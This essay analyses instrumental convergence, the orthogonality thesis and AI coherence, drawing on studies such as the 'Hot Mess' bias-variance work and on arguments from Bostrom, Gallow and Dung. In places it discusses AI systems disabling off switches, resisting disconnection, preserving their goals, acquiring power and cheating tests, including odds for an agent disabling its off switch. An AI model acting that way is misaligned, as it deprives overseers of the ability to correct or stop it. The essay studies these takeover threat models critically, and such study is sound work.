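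Yudkowsky allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that any incoherence in a powerful machine may be too subtle for us to notice, so we may as well treat the machine as coherent. This is reasonable for an agent that is better than we are at everything, but it does not apply to present models, whose mistakes are often easy to see.

### Asking models what they prefer

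One way to test the prediction is to ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, as Mazeika and colleagues did in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices, and report that the choices were highly coherent, more so in larger models. If they are right, at least one sort of coherence increases with scale, as predicted.

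This result concerns preferences more directly than a model's mistakes do. But a forced choice between two outcomes cannot by itself reveal a preferential gap. If the model picks the egg half the time and the album half the time, it may be indifferent or have a gap. As Thornley suggests, we could tell the difference by adding a dollar to the egg and asking again. If the choices stayed evenly split after many small improvements to the egg, the model's preferences would be incomplete, however well a utility function fitted its other answers.

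A utility function can also fit a model's answers without describing its actions. Gemma2 27B could state which option its rule favoured and then choose another. Similarly, a model might rank a thousand imaginary outcomes consistently because it learned from its training text how people talk about them, yet the ranking might not affect how it builds a tower. To test whether the ranking guides its actions, we would have to offer the model real trades during a task and see whether it gave up readings, time or reward at the rates its answers implied.

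### The "hot mess" study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a different question about coherence. When a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They give it the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result. Variance measures how much its results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

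Suppose two models each estimate the height of a 15 cm tower many times, and we measure error as the average squared distance from the true height.

| | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 14.58 cm | 0.14 cm | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Erratic model | 14.80 cm | 0.40 cm | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |

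The models are equally inaccurate, but they need different remedies. Averaging ten separate estimates cuts variance to a tenth and leaves bias unchanged. This reduces the erratic model's error from 0.20 to 0.056, but the steady model's only to 0.182. The steady model's error is mostly bias, so it needs a more accurate way of estimating.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave if, for example, someone wanted to disconnect it. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how far apart probabilities were instead of using squared distances. Other measures gave similar results.

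In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer about hard questions, so this might show only that hard questions produce erratic answers. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task. They grouped the answers to each science question by whether the model had reasoned more or less than usual, and grouped the attempts at each software repair by whether it had taken more or fewer actions than usual. The longer attempts were clearly more erratic, although they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

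This comparison controls for task difficulty, but it does not show that long reasoning causes erratic answers. A model may reason for longer on some attempts because its reasoning started badly or became muddled, which may also make its answer unpredictable. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which would be surprising if longer reasoning itself made answers erratic. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to correct mistakes.

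Among the study's Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as models got larger, but on hard questions bias fell faster.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a simpler experiment. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. When the networks had to continue from their own earlier steps, larger ones came closer to the lowest point, and bias again shrank faster than variance with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep heading there over many steps.

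Averaging helped, as it did with the erratic model above. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. But they note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world. For example, an agent can average ten readings before it stacks a block, but it cannot average ten attempts at sending an email.

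They therefore predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Inconsistent results and incoherent preferences

Even if this prediction is right, it would not by itself refute the claim that capable agents become coherent, because an agent can have error-incoherence without incoherent preferences, or the reverse.

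The agent in the money pump makes the same three swaps every time. If its task was to keep its coins, it always ends up three short, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is zero, even though its preferences are incoherent. A second agent always prefers taller towers and always uses the best means it has, but its ruler gives noisy readings. It will build different towers from the same blocks, so much of its error may be variance, although its preferences are coherent.

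Bias does not always indicate a wrong goal either. A model that measures with a ruler that is slightly too long will underestimate every height by the same proportion, and a model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer each time. Both may have the goal of answering correctly. Conversely, an agent can pursue a wrong goal by varied means. Suppose a coding model has the goal of avoiding work and breaks a different part of the program on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues record which tests each attempt passes, so they would measure high variance even though the goal was constant.

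The two kinds of incoherence can also occur together, when the agent's preference itself varies. If it pays a coin to swap A for B at one moment and a coin to swap back at the next, it loses money just as the agent with circular preferences does. In one of the study's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. It may have had no settled preference, or it may have had one that it expressed unreliably, or it may have settled on a preference in each run and kept it to the end of that run. We could find out more by asking the same question several times within one run and letting the model act on its answer.

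Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model's error of 0.20 is half bias and half variance, and a larger model's error of 0.05 consists of 0.01 of bias and 0.04 of variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04. The larger model is more consistent, and it counts as more incoherent only because its bias has fallen even further. This is compatible with the prediction that capable agents waste less, and Hägele and colleagues say that a model can have a lower error and a higher error-incoherence.

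Their tasks also gave models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which mostly had clear right answers. They expect it to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing, since better training would remove the variance and the rest of the bias but leave the model skilled at the wrong task. A model rewarded for passing tests might then cheat more reliably as it improved, and its error-incoherence would fall.

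## What the orthogonality thesis needs from rational agents

How reliably AI systems act on what they know matters a great deal to an argument that combines Bostrom's two theses. In outline, it runs:

1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. Some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal.
3. Intelligent agents take effective means to their goals.
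4. So a highly intelligent agent will probably pursue those means, whatever its final goal is.

Step 1, the orthogonality thesis, states only a possibility. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that we could easily give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing. Step 2 is about causes and effects, which Hume thought reason could discover. Step 4 is a prediction, so step 3 has to be one too. But step 3 is easy to read as a norm, that intelligent agents *ought* to take effective means, and we cannot predict from a norm alone what agents will do.

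Bostrom moves from step 2 to step 4 in one sentence, writing that attaining certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued". Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, similarly describes convergence as the idea that many agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue power". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to this inference. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. An agent that takes effective means will therefore not pursue everything that would help it, since some useful things are not worth pursuing.

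### Why the thesis is about intelligence

Bostrom states his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think that certain final goals are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. His indifference is simply a fact about him and isn't based on a strange theory about Tuesdays.

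Parfit thinks a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom does not take a side, because the man could still be very good at predicting, planning and finding means to his ends. He could book a painful operation for a Tuesday three months away and arrange everything around it flawlessly. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be excellent at reaching its goals and lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. Bostrom wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality may still be very powerful.

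The man does not violate the instrumental norm either. On Monday he wants to avoid pain on every day but Tuesday, and booking the operation for Tuesday is an effective way to do that. Calling him irrational therefore requires a norm about ends.

### If Hume is wrong about motivation

Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs alone never move anyone to act, would support the orthogonality thesis against one objection. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips is pointless, and that this belief would make it stop. If Hume is right, the machine might believe this and still make paperclips.

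Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false. First, beliefs might motivate, but a strong enough standing desire could overpower them. A machine's belief that paperclips are worthless might motivate it much less than its desire to make them. Second, a highly intelligent machine might lack the beliefs that motivate. It could be a superb engineer without ever forming a view about what is worth making. Third, someone might be able to build a highly intelligent system in which nothing clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire, and to direct it at any goal.

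The first of these is the most modest, since it requires only that one desire can be strong enough to outweigh the others. The third affects step 3, because every version of the instrumental norm applies only to agents that have ends and beliefs about means. A system without anything like a belief could neither break the norm nor comply with it, so if it reliably took effective means, we would have to explain that by how it was built or trained.

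### The symmetry challenge

A more ambitious Humean defence of step 1 is that reason judges only means. No final goal is then contrary to reason, so even a *perfectly rational* agent could want nothing but paperclips. The difficulty is explaining why reason cannot judge final goals.

A sceptical Humean answers that no action is rationally required or forbidden, so choosing ineffective means to a goal is not irrational either. Suppose two machines want paperclips equally and both see how to make them, but only one does so. On this view neither is irrational, so calling a machine perfectly rational does not help us predict whether it will act on its goals. Hampton thought Hume had understood this position better than his modern followers.

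Instrumentalists hold that reason makes one demand, the instrumental norm, which requires agents to take the means to their ends. This norm applies to all agents whatever they desire, and if Dreier is right, it cannot come from a further desire. In that case, at least one norm does not depend on desire, so instrumentalists can no longer reject norms about final goals by claiming that every norm depends on desire. Korsgaard goes further and argues that we can be required to take means only if we are also required to have certain ends. If she is right, perfect rationality may rule out wanting only paperclips.

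Instrumentalists can reasonably reply that the means-end norm only requires an agent's intentions and beliefs to fit together, which does not favour any particular goal. They may then have to accept other coherence requirements, such as a ban on circular preferences, but an agent that wants only paperclips can be perfectly coherent, and so can the madman who intends to start a nuclear war. Anyone who condemns either goal has to argue for a norm about the content of goals. The symmetry challenge removes one argument that no such norm could exist, but it is not an argument for one.

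The possibility in step 1 remains either way. Even if it is irrational to care only about paperclips, a company could still build an intelligent machine that does, just as people build houses that break planning rules. The challenge defeats the claim that rationality constrains only the choice of means and is therefore compatible with any goal, but Bostrom's thesis does not need that claim.

The challenge causes more difficulty for step 3. Suppose a defender of the argument says that highly intelligent agents will take effective means *because* reason requires it and they respond to what reason requires. A critic can reply that they will also respond to any other requirements of reason, including a requirement not to have worthless goals. The defender would then have to explain why intelligence makes agents obey one norm but not the others. Defenders are safer not basing their prediction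 on a norm at all.

### From seeing a means to taking it

The model in the tower case recognised that it had a reason to measure again, but this was not enough to make it do so. In a footnote, Bostrom explains that he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He points out that we would not normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of most of their goals. The example also shows how weak the connection between recognising a reason and acting on it can be, because many people know exactly why they should file but put it off until the last evening.

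If an instrumental norm exists, people who recognise a means to their goals but don't take it are irrational. The norm doesn't determine how many such people there are, so we need something else to connect recognising a means with taking it.

If intelligence is defined as success at reaching goals, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, then a highly intelligent agent takes effective means to its goals by definition. But we would still have to ask whether the systems people build will be intelligent in that sense. A machine that found brilliant plans but rarely carried them out would not count as highly intelligent under this definition.

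Design is more promising. Bostrom writes that if designers succeed in giving an agent a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. A program that scores every plan and always executes the one with the highest score will act on the best plan it finds, unless it malfunctions. He also suggests predicting an AI's behaviour by inheritance when engineers create it by copying a human brain in detail. The copy might keep the person's motives, but presumably it would also keep the person's tendency to procrastinate. Developers use neither method to build language models. They train them, without writing code that makes the model carry out its best plan.

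That leaves selection in training. Training usually rewards results, so a policy that recognises a useful means and takes it will tend to replace one that recognises it and does nothing. Gemma2's knowing-doing gap narrowed after training, which fits this, as does Grace's argument that wasteful agents tend to disappear. For current systems, this seems the best support for step 3. But training can only act on choices that come up in it. A model that developers reward for working software may learn to test its programs before submitting them. It might have learned a general readiness to use whatever means it sees, or just a habit of testing programs. If it has learned only the habit, we can infer little about whether it would try to avoid being switched off. Developers can also penalise particular means, and a model might learn to avoid those means however useful they were.

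The argument does not need perfectly reliable agents, and how much reliability it needs depends on how many steps the means takes. Suppose an agent has an independent one-in-four chance of acting on each means it recognises. If it can disable its off switch in a single step and has ten opportunities, it has a 94% chance of doing so at least once. But if gaining control of a company takes ten steps, and missing any of them ruins the plan, its chance of success is about one in a million. The knowing-doing gap therefore protects much better against long schemes than against single harmful acts.

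### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for expecting an AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI may become more intelligent than people and escape their control. This seems to require general intelligence, which would make a machine better than people at every kind of thinking. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so such a machine, if its goal were to make paperclips, should be able to ask whether they are worth making. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal. This is most plausible if intelligence means only skill at reaching the goals an agent already has. Müller and Cannon conclude that the thesis is false in the sense that case requires, though they do not reject it altogether.

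Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that an agent can be able to reconsider a goal without having a motive to change it. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do, without caring about the answer. If it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to change its goal, since doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. Dung grants that people revise their final goals, but suggests that an AI's goal may be more like our basic drives, such as wanting air, which nobody decides to give up after reflection. He adds that Olle Häggström also argued against Müller and Cannon, in 2021.

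Häggström himself had raised a different objection to the thesis in 2018. Suppose there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. He notes that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second, so fewer may hold both than these figures suggest.

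Dung answers that the supposed link between judgement and motivation concerns what we should *call* a moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the link do not deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it. They say that she is not sincerely judging that she ought to act, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people mean by it. They would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

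These replies adequately defend step 1. But Dung's separation of understanding from motivation raises a question about step 3. If a machine can know what morality requires and be unmoved, perhaps it can also know what its own goal requires and be unmoved. The machine may have no desire to be moral, but it does want paperclips, and that desire could motivate it to take the means to them. But the man with the persimmon on his refrigerator had a suitable desire too. Dung says that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. Even if that is true, some things that contribute to those goals might not motivate it.

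Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding what it does. They can train systems to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some systems that play video games find a trick for collecting points, such as moving in circles, and repeat it forever. This supports step 1, and also step 3, because the training makes the systems effective. But it supports these steps only if the reward indicates the system's goal, which Dung accepts in a thin sense of "goal" that describes patterns of behaviour. He leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of skills that a superintelligence would need.

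Intelligence might come with certain goals more often than with others. Dung discusses Peter Railton's 2020 suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If they do, a highly intelligent system would probably have some moral sensitivity. That would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but it would weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe.

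### What it takes to promote a goal

Step 2 says that some means would help with almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "help" means here, or in his terms, what it is to *promote* a goal. He restates Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
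2. Almost whatever its goals are, acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts that the argument is valid and that its first premise is true. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella because doing so promotes that goal, but has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes. Whether the second premise is true depends on what it means to promote a goal. Roughly, an action promotes a goal on a probabilistic account if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and on a fit-based account if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes.

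In an example from Gallow that shows why the choice matters, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Buying a dairy would make the milk more likely to arrive by this evening than doing nothing would, but less likely than walking to the shop would. Whether buying the dairy promotes the goal on the probabilistic account therefore depends on what we compare it with. On the fit-based account, the agent who has just bought a dairy is arguably no closer to having delivered any milk. Sharadin says that one such goal does not refute Bostrom, whose claim is about a wide range of goals and not every possible one. But he argues more generally that neither account supports the second premise and that accepting either one undermines it. He concludes that convergence arguments should not worry us unless someone offers an account of promotion that supports them.

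This conclusion seems too strong. We can make the prediction without using the word "promote". If an agent calculates that acquiring resources has the highest expected utility, and it acts on its calculations, it will acquire resources. Sharadin's challenge does show that the argument would establish little even if it succeeded. A *reason* to acquire resources may be weaker than the agent's reasons to do something else, as the milk carrier's would be. We would still have to show that acquiring resources is the best option for most goals, and that the agent will take the option it judges best.

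### Goals chosen at random

Gallow asks which option would be best for an agent whose goals we know nothing about. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so he grants step 3 in full. He represents her desires by assigning each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies her. He expects no outcome to satisfy her better than any other, makes high and low numbers equally likely, and assumes that we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes another.

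With only two options, A and B, these assumptions make her equally likely to prefer either. The difference between their expected utilities is

Σ D(W) × (P_A(W) − P_B(W)), summed over every outcome W.

D(W) is how well W satisfies Sia, and P_A(W) and P_B(W) are the probabilities of W if she chooses A or B. The differences in probability add up to zero, so the average value of D cancels out. What remains is a sum of independent random numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer B as A, whatever A and B are. For example, Gallow's result implies that she is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as taking it over.

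Gallow also finds that Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given option when she has three, and at least a 12.5% chance when she has four. These results assume that no outcome can follow from more than one of her options, which is true if an outcome includes what she did to bring it about.

Gallow does find three biases. One is that, if the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose options whose results are more certain. The value of an option with one certain outcome is a single random number, while the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two such numbers, which varies only about 71% as much. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. But Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology would generally make Sia's future more certain. If anything, making herself more intelligent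 might make it less certain, because she could not foresee what she would then choose.

The second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her take the first. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires. If each result is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

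The third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one, there is a four in five chance that her favourite is not the first, so she will probably wait. This differs from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, someone with random desires is more likely to play.

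Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that these biases do not show that catastrophe is the default outcome. His result about two options is surprising mainly because of what he counts as a random desire. How much Sia likes a world where she makes a million paperclips on Monday is independent of how much she likes one where she makes them on Tuesday. Her desires are like the utility function that Shah constructed to fit any behaviour, which could value one exact sequence of events. By contrast, someone who wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible values many different histories equally if they contain the same number of digits. More computing power would help with many goals of this kind, but Gallow's random sampling hardly ever produces them.

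Gallow defends the lottery by saying that if nobody designs Sia's desires, the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect some desires more than others. This is a fair reply to anyone who bases the prediction on the thesis alone, but the thesis does not imply that all possible goals are equally likely. Gallow allows that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task, and he calls for empirical work on what future systems will want. His argument does not count against predictions based on what we know about a particular system's goals and situation.

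### An agent that drops its goal

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Bostrom reasons that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent the goal from changing. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It has not failed before it abandons the goal, and although it neglects the means afterwards, it no longer has the goal.

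Suppose a builder needs two days to finish a tower, and will lose interest in towers overnight unless it presses a button today. It doesn't press the button, and on the second day it stops building. Critics argue that the builder made its mistake on the first day, when it still wanted the tower and knew it would never finish without pressing the button. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent can rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. But the instrumental norm prohibits neglecting means, and an agent can neglect a means long before the resulting failure. Someone who intends to fly in June and knowingly lets his passport expire in May has neglected a means in May.

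Under the wide form of the norm, the builder complies if it gives up the tower on the first day, so Southan and colleagues are right that this norm does not forbid an agent to drop its goal. The critics are right that if the builder still intends all day to finish the tower but decides not to press the button, it violates the norm that same day, though Finlay would doubt that it still intended to finish. Only the narrow norm would require every agent with a goal to protect that goal, and it also required Finlay to steal the sapphire ring.

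Whether an AI *would* press such a button depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips makes ten on the first day and can either keep its goal or switch to wanting cakes.

| | Made on day 1 | Made on day 2 | Score by its goal on day 1 | Score by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switches to cakes | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |

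A planner that judges both days by its present goal will keep that goal, even without a norm requiring it to. A planner that judges each day by the goal it will have on that day is indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it. If it could choose any new goal, it would do best to pick one that is very easy to achieve. Southan and colleagues can accept these predictions about both planners because their argument is about what rationality requires. It counts against the expectation that every agent will guard its goals just because it is rational.

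Bostrom expects that even agents that judge everything by their present goals will sometimes change their final goals, because doing so serves the present ones better. An agent whose trading partners can inspect its goals might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it. An agent might also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part takes up a lot of space and will almost never affect a decision.
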